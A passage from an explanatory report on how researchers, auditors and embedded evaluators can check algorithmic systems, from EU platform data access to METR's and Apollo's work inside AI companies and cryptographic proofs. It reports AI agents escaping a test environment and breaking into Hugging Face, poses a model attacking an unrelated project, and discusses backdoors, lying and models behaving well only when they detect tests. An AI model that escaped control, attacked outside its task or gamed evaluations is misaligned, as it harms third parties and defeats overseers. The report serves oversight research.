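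Reporters have a better chance of getting public data, because applicants for it need no affiliation. A freelancer investigating election manipulation might well qualify, but a reporter employed by a profit-making newspaper may find it harder to show independence from commercial interests. Success also depends on the platform. About a quarter of applications to X succeed, compared with about three-quarters of those to TikTok, according to figures in another of Bruns's conference reports.

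For non-public data, a newsroom's realistic option is to help design tests that a university team runs, much as Lighthouse Reports did with Amsterdam. A four-month wait rules this out for breaking news. The Act also requires large platforms to pay for a yearly independent audit and to give the auditors the data they need, but this access does not extend to outsiders who want to check the auditors' work.

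### What the records could explain

A ranking log records which posts were candidates for a feed, what the model predicted for each, and where each ranked. Suppose a feed gives likes a weight of 1 and replies a weight of 20, and one viewer's log contains these two posts.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score with a reply weight of 20 | Score with a reply weight of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
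| Angry political post | 5% | 2% | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Friend's holiday photo | 30% | 0.5% | 0.40 | 0.35 |

The angry post came first, but halving the reply weight would have put the photo first. With the log and the weights, a researcher can therefore say that the high weight on replies decided the order for this viewer, which is a local explanation. Repeating the calculation for a million feeds would turn this local explanation into a mechanism claim about how often replies lift angry posts. Epstein and colleagues would need such logs to fully test their explanation of X's feed.

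Outsiders couldn't tell from the log why the model made its predictions. The recalculation also assumes that viewers would keep behaving as before, but both they and the model would adapt to a changed feed.

Records of platforms' own experiments fill part of this gap. If a platform halved the weight it gives replies for 1% of users for a month, the records would show how those users' behaviour changed. Because these tests are randomised, a researcher who obtained the records would have evidence of cause and effect without running an experiment. But companies measure what interests them, such as time spent, and rarely ask whether users have come to dislike their political opponents. A researcher would also need the records of every test of the setting, since a company could otherwise share only the favourable ones. Comparing the results with what the company later launched could also support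 a claim about purpose. If a platform knew that a change reduced hostility and dropped it because people visited less often, that decision would be stronger evidence of its priorities than its help pages.

Change histories may be the most useful internal data, because every other kind of evidence depends on knowing which version of the system was running. With a dated list of changes, readers of the chronological experiment would have known about the emergency measures, and outside testers could check whether a feed changed during their study. The list can't prove that a change caused what followed, especially around an election, when users change their behaviour too.

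Researchers first have to know that such records exist. Platforms must publish catalogues of their data, but Bruns reports that these remain superficial, so applicants have to guess what a company might hold. Wagner made the same complaint about Meta. Some of the data may not exist, because storing every prediction for every candidate post would take a great deal of space. A platform may truthfully reply that it deletes them.

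### Privacy and secure data rooms

The records that best explain a feed are also among the most intimate. A list of everything a person lingered on can reveal an illness, a pregnancy or a political doubt they have told nobody about. Platforms can also point to the Cambridge Analytica scandal. In the 2010s Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at Cambridge University, used a personality quiz to collect data from Facebook users and their friends, and passed it to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Facebook later estimated that this affected up to 87 million people, most of whom had never opened the quiz.

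During the debate over Article 40, platforms argued that researchers could not be trusted with such sensitive data. According to Bruns, Weller replied that the same companies regularly sell data to paying customers. This is a strong reply to X, which sold public posts while refusing them to researchers, but a weaker one for viewing histories, which are far more revealing. TikTok has argued that looser safeguards for researchers could conflict with the GDPR. The delegated regulation largely resolves this for non-public data, because an approved request creates a legal obligation to share and so gives the platform a lawful basis under the GDPR. Researchers need their own lawful basis and must show that they have assessed the risks.

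The main practical safeguard is what the regulation calls a secure processing environment, a protected computer system that the data never leave. Researchers log in under their own names, analyse the data there and take away only results, such as averages for large groups. The operator must limit researchers to the data in the approved request, keep records of what they do and provide enough computing power for the project. Academics can already apply to reanalyse data from Meta's 2020 studies in a similar environment at the University of Michigan. Kogan could not have taken 87 million profiles from such a system, though a researcher could still memorise or photograph details about someone they know.

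Researchers can also answer many questions with less data than people assume. To find out how often the reply weight decides the order of two posts, a researcher needs predictions and positions, but not names, messages or the text of the posts. A researcher studying teenagers can use age bands instead of birth dates.

Secure rooms also make research harder to check, because other scientists can't rerun an analysis on data they aren't allowed to see. Goanta and Iamnitchi expect that some results may be too sensitive for ordinary peer review. The regulation lets either the platform or a third party run the room, and a platform that keeps the access records could see each query its critics make. A university or public archive would be a better host for research that might embarrass the company.

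## Access to AI models and evaluators inside AI companies

Article 40 can give researchers access to a platform's records, but it doesn't mention the trained model behind them. Some AI developers have voluntarily offered more access. In October and November 2026, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, announced that outside evaluators would work inside their companies with access to some internal records, tools and staff. These evaluators can support mechanism claims that nobody could establish from a chatbot's answers. But the companies decide how much the evaluators see and can keep evidence out of the evaluators' reports.

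### What a model's answers leave out

Up to January 2024, as far as the public knew, outside auditors of the most advanced private models had worked mainly from inputs and outputs, sometimes with a few documents such as model cards. Casper and colleagues argue that auditors need more than this to find a model's faults or explain them. Auditors can try only a tiny fraction of the questions people might ask a language model, so they have to guess which ones matter. They can easily miss a backdoor, a behaviour that only a secret trigger sets off, because the model answers normally without the trigger.

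Auditors who see only answers also can't examine the parts of a system separately. Suppose a chatbot refuses to answer a question about medicine doses. The model may have learned in training to refuse such questions, the system prompt may forbid answering them, or a filter may have replaced the model's answer. The user sees the same refusal in each case. An auditor with outside-the-box access could read the prompt, the filter's settings and the logs to find out which part caused the refusal. If it was the model, the training data might show where it learned to refuse.

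White-box access helps an auditor examine what happens inside the model. The auditor can calculate how small changes to an input would alter the output, and use this to search for failures systematically. Further training can reveal harmful abilities that the model doesn't normally show. The most useful technique for explaining the model's behavior is probably to study and change its activations. If the model answers the question about doses once the auditor suppresses an internal pattern associated with danger, that pattern probably helped cause the refusal. The auditor still wouldn't know why the model had developed the pattern, or whether anyone had intended it to.

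In the paper's classification, outside-the-box access doesn't include permission to run the model. An auditor who has every document but can't run the model can't test whether the documents are accurate.

Google took the opposite view in 2021 while lobbying the EU over a draft of the AI Act. It said there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than access to source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated. Google had a point about performance, since reading code is a poor way to measure an error rate, but that doesn't justify refusing the code to someone who wants to explain an error.

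Casper and colleagues also want auditors to state what access they had. "Independent experts found no sign of deception" is a much weaker claim if the experts saw only the model's replies.

### More queries or a deeper look?

Goyal and colleagues measured the benefit of deeper access by simulating auditors with different resources. Each simulated auditor was a probe, a small neural network trained to answer an audit question using the parts of another model it could access. The researchers varied the probe's depth of access, its number of queries and its size, which represented the auditor's computing power. Deeper access included the model's hidden layers, the stages of calculation between input and output.

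| Audit question | Models examined | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| How far apart are the model's average predictions for two groups? | 1,650 small classifiers | More queries and a larger probe |
| Did the developer report the real response, or the response to a different input? | 1,500 small classifiers | Deeper access, especially to layers near the input |
| Is the model's reply a lie? | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | Access to one hidden layer |

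The first result is statistically unsurprising. Suppose a lending model approves 60% of applicants in one group and 45% in another, a gap of 15 percentage points. An auditor who tests 50 applicants from each group will typically misestimate that gap by about 10 points because of who happens to be in the sample. With 5,000 from each group, the typical error falls to about one point. Seeing how the model processed each applicant in the smaller sample would reduce this error much less.

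In the second task, the developer cheats. For example, an auditor might send an application that the model would reject, and the developer might return the model's response to a richer applicant. "Approved" looks plausible by itself. The layers near the input probably helped most because they still carry much of the detail of the application the model processed, which won't match the one the auditor sent.

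For detecting lies, seeing one hidden layer made the biggest difference, while more queries and a larger probe helped modestly. When the researchers tested the probes on kinds of lies that weren't in the training data, more access did not always improve the results, though a larger probe did. Perhaps the probes had learned details specific to the lies they were trained on.

These results weaken the case for deeper access when an auditor wants to test a simple claim about a model's behaviour. A regulator who wants to know whether a hiring tool favours men should probably ask for thousands of queries before asking for activations. Goyal and colleagues suggest that a company unwilling to reveal a model's internals could bargain with auditors by offering more queries or computing power instead. But the first task assumes honest responses, and an auditor doesn't know in advance whether the developer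 is cheating, so even a fairness audit may need some deeper access as a check.

The experiments also leave much of the earlier argument untested. The classifiers had only five inputs and learned from artificial data, and the researchers, unlike real auditors, knew every right answer. Better methods might achieve more with the same resources. None of the tasks involved documents or staff, and detecting a lie with a probe doesn't explain why the model lied.

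An earlier experiment that Goyal and colleagues cite comes closer to explanation. Teams competed to discover a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model. A team with the model's parameters and training data found it, but a team that could only query the model did not. Because the successful team had both the parameters and the training data, the comparison can't show which mattered more. In another study they cite, lie detectors that used a model's internals did only slightly better than detectors that used its replies.

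### METR's staff at Anthropic

Outside evaluators have usually tested a model in its final form, shortly before release. Apollo Research, which investigates whether models secretly work against their developers, considers this too late. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a model can do damage while only the company's staff are using it, and that many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

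The essay's main example is a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, spending six days at OpenAI's offices. They could examine only seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

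In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. The evaluators would watch models develop during training, follow decisions about those models and talk to staff, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). The company acknowledged that there were no standards for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

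By October 15, six people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, had begun work at Anthropic. Anthropic gave them company equipment and office space, and let them use its internal tools and systems on almost the same terms as its own risk assessment team, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). METR publishes its own conclusions and Anthropic cannot veto them, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). However, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes) notes that Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

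Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate. Accenture's independence is less clear than METR's, because Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, and a firm with that much invested in a partnership may hesitate to embarrass its partner.

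METR had already shown what a reviewer with access to non-public material can contribute. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research, partly on the basis of a survey of staff who used the model. METR (2026) found that the survey was too small and too crudely worded to show much, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic's published reasons therefore did not establish its conclusion, but METR agreed with it because of later evidence, including METR's own tests of the model.

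### Four assessors at OpenAI

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". The programme OpenAI announced on November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, is narrower. Each of the four assessors has its own assignment, according to the assessors' announcements and the quotations in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

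| Assessor | What it examines | What it may see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models might secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models and earlier saved versions, relevant training data, test results, monitoring records, some staff |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for good results | Saved versions of the model, and records of its training, tests and monitoring |
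| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation | A handful of models with their unedited reasoning, selected tests, transcripts, safety documents |
| Goodfire | Problems that arise while a model is training | The internals of models |

Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has six weeks, starting in early December. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff beforehand and decides on any request for more access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the arrangement is not comparable to employee-like access.

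The assessors write their own reports, but OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information or delay publication. OpenAI may not ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it is not allowed to publish any results about such models, however worrying.

An unusual rule also bars Apollo from publishing what an OpenAI employee tells it unless the company formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it by other means. If an engineer mentioned that a safeguard had been off for a week, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or evidence such as a log. The rule prevents Apollo from publishing gossip or honest mistakes as fact, but it also makes it harder to report things that OpenAI never recorded. Apollo can at least disclose when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

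Critics have focused on the assessors' contact with employees. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they discuss anything substantial. Von Arx objects that employees tell evaluators what the evaluators are missing and could hardly know to request.

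OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such assessments exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. But on December 4, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported that Apollo had warned the limits might prevent it from answering its main questions.

Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and considers all four assessors credible, but thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make models safer, though it also plans to publish some. The public may therefore learn less from Goodfire than from the other three assessors, even though it has the clearest white-box assignment.

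The first assignments cover models during training and inside the company. A teacher who wants to know why ChatGPT answers a 15-year-old differently from an adult will not find the answer in these reports, but an assessor assigned to that question could look for it.

### A conclusion without its evidence

On November 5, METR published its first large assessment of Anthropic, which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR's staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29, mostly before the October announcement. They held about 15 interviews and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said that 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate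 would not have been surprising.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk.

Readers can examine the part of the argument that relies on benchmark scores. METR used an index that combines the results of many tests, and found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that other assumptions about the tests' difficulty gave results from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Across that range, a year's work would bring between about 13 months and nearly three years of progress at the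 old pace. A reader who has only the index can't do much to narrow the range. Other evidence informed METR's judgement, but outsiders can't see it or decide whether they would have interpreted it the same way. METR notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The claim about what caused the acceleration is even harder to check. METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for roughly 80% of it. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training as an explanation, but Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed, and the public version omits some of the evidence METR used to weigh the rival explanations. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), it also omits the analysis of what might slow further progress. Readers must therefore rely largely on METR's judgment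 about whether the acceleration will continue.

METR in turn had to rely on Anthropic's records and interviews, and neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models. Those models' scores were important. Mowshowitz argues that the released models alone could suggest a single jump in ability and otherwise no change of pace, but that the internal models' scores make this reading untenable. If Anthropic had recorded those scores wrongly, METR might not have noticed.

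Access let METR compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had greatly increased the speed of research but had not doubled it. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, though it found a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better. The public statement matched Anthropic's best guess, but readers could not have known how close that guess was to a doubling.

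The line mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Redaction doesn't always do this much damage. In early 2026, METR assessed AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report says otherwise. METR can make such statements because it keeps the right to disclose whether redactions occurred and whether its findings depended on them. In November it also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. A reporter covering the November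 assessment can therefore write that METR's estimate of a doubling rests partly on evidence that Anthropic withheld. Failing to mention the withheld evidence would make the estimate sound much easier to check than it is.

### Replaying an attack

Embedded evaluators study how a company develops its models, but outsiders may also need to explain something one model did. The investigators of the Hugging Face breach couldn't query the main model involved, so they couldn't rerun the situation with it. A made-up case shows what they might have learned from a rerun. Suppose a tester gives a model a hacking exercise, and the model attacks a real software project unrelated to the exercise.

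The model may have treated the project as part of the exercise, it may not have recognised that the attack would hurt anyone, or it may have recognised that the project was outside the exercise and that the attack would cause harm, and gone ahead anyway. The transcript of a single run is weak evidence for any of these explanations, because a model's stated reasons may not be the ones that determined its actions. Replaying the run is more informative, because the tester can change one condition and see whether the behaviour changes.

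The tester might rerun the scenario and tell the model that the project belongs to a real, unrelated person. If the model attacked at least as often, it probably hadn't attacked merely because nobody had told it the target was real. A misunderstanding would still be possible, because the model might not believe the statement, since a fictional test could also include it.

The tester could also ask the model separately whether such an attack would be harmful. If it nearly always answered yes, ignorance of the harm would be a poor explanation. But a model that answers correctly when asked may never take the harm into account while pursuing a task.

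It is hard to compare the model with a newer one if the newer one attacks less but mentions being tested more often. The newer model may be less prone to attack, or better at detecting tests and behaving well in them. Suppose the older model attacks in 40 of 100 runs and never mentions a test, while the newer one attacks in 10 of 100 and mentions a test in 60. If all 10 attacks came in the other 40 runs, the attack rate in runs with no mention of a test fell from 40% to 25%, a much smaller drop than the overall one from 40% to 10%. Even this comparison is uncertain, because a model can detect a test without mentioning it.

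The test's settings also matter. If the tester had switched off the model's cybersecurity safeguards, the result would be weak evidence of how the deployed system behaves, because a customer using the model with its safeguards on might never see such an attack. Switching them off still wouldn't explain why the model attacked, because removing an obstacle doesn't give the model a reason to attack.

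Replays like these require control over the model's instructions and surroundings, but not access to its internals. Someone with white-box access could look for internal signs that the model thought it was being tested, suppress them and run the scenario again. If the attacks continued at the same rate, the model's belief that it was being tested would be a much weaker explanation for them. The training records might show whether the model had been rewarded for succeeding by forbidden means, which replays can't reveal.

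### Why companies set limits, and how evaluators reply

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that both companies pressed for significant control over what evaluators can publish because they feared exposing trade secrets. Anthropic says it does not publish everything itself because some information could help malicious people and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. It says evaluators can instead examine the secret evidence and tell the public their conclusions.

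Security is a good reason to control how outsiders use a model. Goyal and colleagues note that even people who can only send queries may be able to extract some of its training data, copy its abilities into another model or find ways past its safeguards. A stolen copy of the parameters would be worse. But Casper and colleagues point out that an auditor can study a model's internals without taking a copy, by running analyses through an interface that returns only the results. Auditors can also work in secure rooms and be legally bound to secrecy, as they are in other industries. Transluce's staff already have to work on OpenAI's premises and devices. With these precautions in place, security is a much weaker reason for the remaining restrictions, such as the need to pre-approve the employees Apollo may talk to.

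Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy on scaling, acknowledged that the November redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said they protected commercially sensitive information that could show other labs how to speed up. This is a stronger argument than ordinary commercial secrecy, because if rapid AI progress is dangerous, a detailed account of how one company achieved it could add to the danger. However, the same argument could justify withholding almost any good evidence about acceleration, and the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors. Outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributed. METR reported the company's reason without endorsing it, and said that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

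Evaluators have mostly responded by insisting on the right to describe the restrictions. Apollo calls this "meta-transparency" and regards it as essential to the pilot. Transluce will report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Readers can then judge how much to trust a report, although they still can't check the withheld evidence.

Somebody with authority over the company could also see the full evidence. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic for the complete assessment. In European cases about credit scores, judges already examine trade secrets and decide how much the applicant may see. At OpenAI, Transluce's unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, which can also hear disputes about access and redactions. The committee, which Transluce describes as independent, belongs to the board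 of the OpenAI Foundation, so it is closer to the company than a court or regulator would be.

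## Checking that an explanation is true of the running system

An evaluator inside a company can compare an explanation with the company's records, but most people who receive an explanation can't. A rejected loan applicant gets a decision and a reason, and a reader of X's code gets a set of rules, but neither can see the running system. Computer scientists have found that people can usually verify little by comparing the decisions and reasons they receive, and that better checks need the developer's cooperation.

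### One decision and one reason

*The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) studies the explanations that companies give for automated decisions, using the example of a bouncer who turns a man away from a club and blames his white shoes. The man can confirm that his shoes are white and that he was turned away, but not that black shoes would have got him in or that the bouncer didn't object to the colour of his skin.

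They divide the facts a system can use into those the provider is willing to mention, such as income, and those it isn't, such as age or nationality. A provider may keep quiet about a fact because using it is illegal or because it is a trade secret. They call a system "legitimate" if changing only the facts the provider won't mention never changes a decision. They ask whether an outsider who sees only decisions and reasons can tell if a system is legitimate.

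Nobody can tell from a single decision whether an explanation is true of the running system. Every possible rule that uses only facts an explanation could legitimately cite can be paired with its opposite, which refuses everyone the rule approves and approves everyone it refuses. For any applicant, one rule in each pair approves and the other refuses, so half of these rules match whatever decision the applicant received. An explanation based on any of them would fit that decision, even if the system had decided by age.

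The proof generously assumes that the provider always gives a reason, and that the reason is about the applicant's own data and fits the decision. Vaguer explanations, such as Facebook's notices about advertisements, are even harder to check. A person with a legal right to a reason can therefore spot wrong facts about themselves in it, but can't otherwise verify it.

### Two reasons that cannot both be true

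False reasons can lead to contradictions, but only when people compare cases. Suppose two made-up borrowers, Anna and Ben, apply to the same lender.

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Income | €30,000 | €30,000 |
| Time at current address | 2 years | 2 years |
| Age | 62 | 49 |
| Decision | Refused | Approved |
| Reason | "We refuse anyone with less than three years at their address." | "We approve anyone who earns more than €25,000." |

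Each reason makes sense alone, but the lender would have refused Ben under the rule in Anna's letter and approved Anna under the rule in Ben's. At least one of the reasons is false or leaves out an exception, though Anna and Ben can't tell which.

If income and time at an address are the only facts the lender admits to using, something else must have caused the different decisions. Le Merrer and Trédan call two cases an incoherent pair when the mentionable facts are the same but the decisions differ. They prove that a system has at least one possible incoherent pair exactly when it uses a fact the provider won't mention. That fact could be age or something else, such as an old debt. The proof assumes that one unchanging system made both decisions, and Anna and Ben don't know whether the lender updated its system between their applications.

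The wording of the reasons also affects whether they can be tested. "Your short time at this address counted against you" could be true even though Ben was approved, so his approval doesn't contradict it. A reporter who collected rules only from refused applicants wouldn't find a contradiction either, because any number of rules for refusing people can be true at once. Explanations of how different data would have changed the result, which the EU's Court of Justice suggested, are easier to test. If the lender told Anna that five years at her address would have been enough, the refusal of an otherwise identical applicant with five years would contradict that explanation.

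Le Merrer and Trédan measured how rare incoherent pairs might be. They trained 30 small neural networks on data on 1,000 German bank customers, each described by 24 facts. They treated four of these facts as unmentionable: employment, sex and marital status (a single entry in the data), age, and being a foreigner. Then they swapped these facts between customers. Swapping all four changed 4.25% of the decisions, and swapping only sex and marital status changed 0.27%.

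By one estimate, a tester would need 160 pairs to be 99% confident of detecting the use of all four facts, and 2,555 for sex and marital status alone. The average rates imply somewhat fewer, about 107 and 1,704, if the tests are independent. Even the lower numbers are too many for one borrower to submit, but a regulator could submit them if the lender had to accept made-up applications. Larger systems are harder to test. Facebook's advertising system, for example, used up to 893 facts about a person.

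### Pooling reasons from many people

People who can't submit made-up applications can still pool the decisions and reasons they have received. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) calculates how many cases they would need to check those reasons.

In their set-up, an auditor has a random sample of people, with the system's decision and explanation for each. Each explanation gives a range of cases, called a region, and a simple rule that should match the model's decisions there. For example, a lender might say that among applicants aged 30 to 40 who earn €25,000 to €35,000, it refuses those with less than three years at their address. The auditor finds the other people in the sample who fall in that region and counts how often the rule and the model disagree about them. If they disagree more often than some limit, such as 10%, the explanation is bad.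 The auditor wants to estimate the share of all explanations that are bad.

The difficulty depends mainly on what the paper calls locality, the share of the population inside the smallest region that any explanation covers. If a region contains one applicant in 10,000, an auditor with 10,000 other applicants will on average find one person to check the explanation against. Leaving out constants and slowly growing factors, the following number of cases is always enough:

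cases = 1 / b² + 1 / (locality × limit² × a²)

Here, a is the relative error the auditor accepts in the limit, and b is the error they accept in the final share. The formula is too rough to give an exact number of cases, but it shows that regions a tenth of the size need about ten times as many. The researchers prove that for any method, there is some model and some set of explanations for which the number of cases must grow nearly this fast. With too few cases, the method gives a wrong estimate at least a third of the time. This is a worst case, and some systems may be easier to check.

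Regions tend to shrink as a model uses more facts, or has what the researchers call a higher dimension. If a region covers half of the population on each fact, and the facts are unrelated, it contains one person in 1,024 with 10 facts and about one in a million with 20.

Explanations with wider regions would be easier to check by pooling, but a simple rule often can't match a complicated model over a wide region. The paper demonstrates this with data on three nested spheres, where the model gives one answer for the middle sphere and the opposite answer for the other two. An explanation for a case on the outer sphere might use a ball-shaped region and a straight boundary between the two answers. Any such explanation is either wrong for at least a sixth of the cases in its region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the population, where d is the number of facts about each case. For 10 facts, that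 is one case in 19,683, and for 20 facts it is about one in 1.2 billion. An accurate explanation would then cover too few people for anyone to check it by pooling.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of users can never audit explanations, even if a campaigning organisation coordinates them. That seems too strong, because the researchers accept that some explanations of models with few inputs can be audited. Users who pool their explanations therefore have a better chance with a model like Amsterdam's, which had 15 inputs, than with Rotterdam's, which had 315. A single contradiction can also disprove a stated rule without an estimate for the whole system. However, the notices real users receive rarely state the region where an explanation applies, which puts them in a worse position than the users in the paper.

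An explanation can pass this test and still mislead. A rule about postcodes might match a model's decisions perfectly even though the model uses nationality instead.

An auditor who can run the model can make up applicants instead of waiting for suitable people to apply. With 1,000 made-up applicants inside a region, however small, they can estimate a 5% rate of disagreement to within about 1.5 percentage points. But they also need to know that it is the model the lender uses. Bekavac and Mayer point out that outsiders cannot confirm that disclosed code is the code that runs. The same is true of a model that a company hands over for testing.

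### Fingerprints and repeatable runs

A developer can make versions easier to identify by publishing a hash of each one it puts into use. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Even a tiny change to the file produces a different hash, and nobody can feasibly create a second file with the same hash. If a company publishes a hash today and gives an auditor the model next year, the auditor can recalculate the hash to check that the file hasn't changed. This doesn't prove that the company ever ran the file, and the hash reveals nothing useful about how the model works.

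A hash covers only the material that went into it. xAI said that old instructions caused Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025 and that the language model had not changed. If so, a hash of the model would have stayed the same. A fingerprint for a deployed system has to include the code, settings and prompts as well as the model. If the lender printed such a fingerprint on every decision, Anna and Ben could see whether the lender claimed to have used the same version for both of them.

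Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, proposes in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* (2026) that AI developers include a hash in the name of every version they deploy. Tang notes that the "Model 4.5" people use today may not be the one they use tomorrow. Makers of other software already publish hashes for the components of their products.

Tang also wants runs to be repeatable, so that the same version always gives the same output for the same input. Chatbot runs usually aren't repeatable, because chatbots choose words partly at random and their calculations can round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next. If runs were repeatable, an auditor could put an input from the company's logs through the fingerprinted version and compare the output with the logged answer. A mismatch would prove that the version, the input or the settings were not as the company had stated.

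A match is weaker evidence, especially for a yes-or-no decision, because different versions agree on most cases. Suppose another version would give the same result 98% of the time. One match would mean very little, but if the company had used that other version, 200 randomly chosen cases would all match less than 2% of the time. The auditor also needs the complete input, which for a social media feed includes the viewer's history and all the candidate posts.

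### Secure hardware and sealed copies

Some processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, whose contents even the computer's owner can't easily read or alter. The processor calculates a hash of the program running there and signs it with a key built into the chip. Tang suggests that developers run the tests for their system cards on such hardware and keep complete transcripts. Readers could then confirm which version of the system the developer tested and that nobody edited the transcripts afterwards.

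Outsiders still wouldn't know whether the test was a good one, or whether the company had run other tests and left them out. They also wouldn't know whether customers get the same version, unless the company ran its public service in secure hardware too. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) points out that everyone also has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

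Some questions come up only after a company has replaced the system, so Tang also proposes sealed copies. Someone would hold an exact copy of the deployed version, and the developer would commit in advance to a date or condition for opening it. The condition could be that public models exceed it on every risk that developers track. Once the copy was opened, anyone could check it against the published hash and repeat the recorded tests.

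A sealed copy can't be used as proof until somebody opens it, and someone refused a loan can't wait years for that. It would be more useful for individual decisions if a court or regulator could open it early. The investigators of the Hugging Face breach might have been able to rerun the incident with a sealed copy, but they would also have needed the logs, because a copy of a system doesn't include what people asked it to do.

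### Proofs that keep the model secret

A company that does not want anyone else to hold a copy of its model can use a zero-knowledge proof. *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025) describes this as a way to convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything more. The company first publishes a commitment, a value that hides the model's parameters but ties the company to them. It can then prove that the committed model produced a particular output.

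*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) applies this to test results. A company publishes its model's test results, along with a proof that contains a hash of the model's parameters. Later, a customer receives an answer with its own proof and hash. If the proof is valid and the hashes match, the tested model also produced the customer's answer. A published hash alone can't show this, because it doesn't connect the model to the customer's answer.

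If Anna's lender used this method, she could be sure that the committed model had refused an applicant with the data in the proof, but not that the data were correct or that a member of staff had followed the model's advice. The proof also wouldn't show why the model refused her. For that, the lender would have to give an explanation and prove that it matched the model. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg mention methods that certify such a match. Combined with a proof of which model made the decision, these methods would give Anna much better grounds to trust the reason she was given.

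Developers can also prove facts about how they trained a model. *ZKBoost* (2026) shows how a developer can prove that an XGBoost model came from a committed dataset by a stated training procedure, while keeping the data and the model secret. XGBoost is a popular method that combines many decision trees, as Rotterdam's model did. Such a proof could have confirmed which data Rotterdam used, but would not have revealed that the data included too few young people.

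*zkLLMPoT* (2026) applies similar proofs to large language models. With these proofs, a developer has only a negligible chance of passing off different parameters as the committed ones, or of claiming a result on a public set of texts that the committed model doesn't achieve. Godinot and colleagues caution that cryptographic methods typically need the provider's active cooperation and may require a lot of extra computing.

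### Audits with hidden test cases

A provider can distort an audit by giving the auditor different answers than its customers get. In August 2026, Godinot and colleagues published a protocol that makes this riskier for the provider by hiding which cases the auditor is testing. It is meant for questions such as whether a lender approves men more often than women.

1. The auditor and the provider agree on a large pool of cases.
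2. The provider runs every case through its model and commits to the answers, so that it can't change them later.
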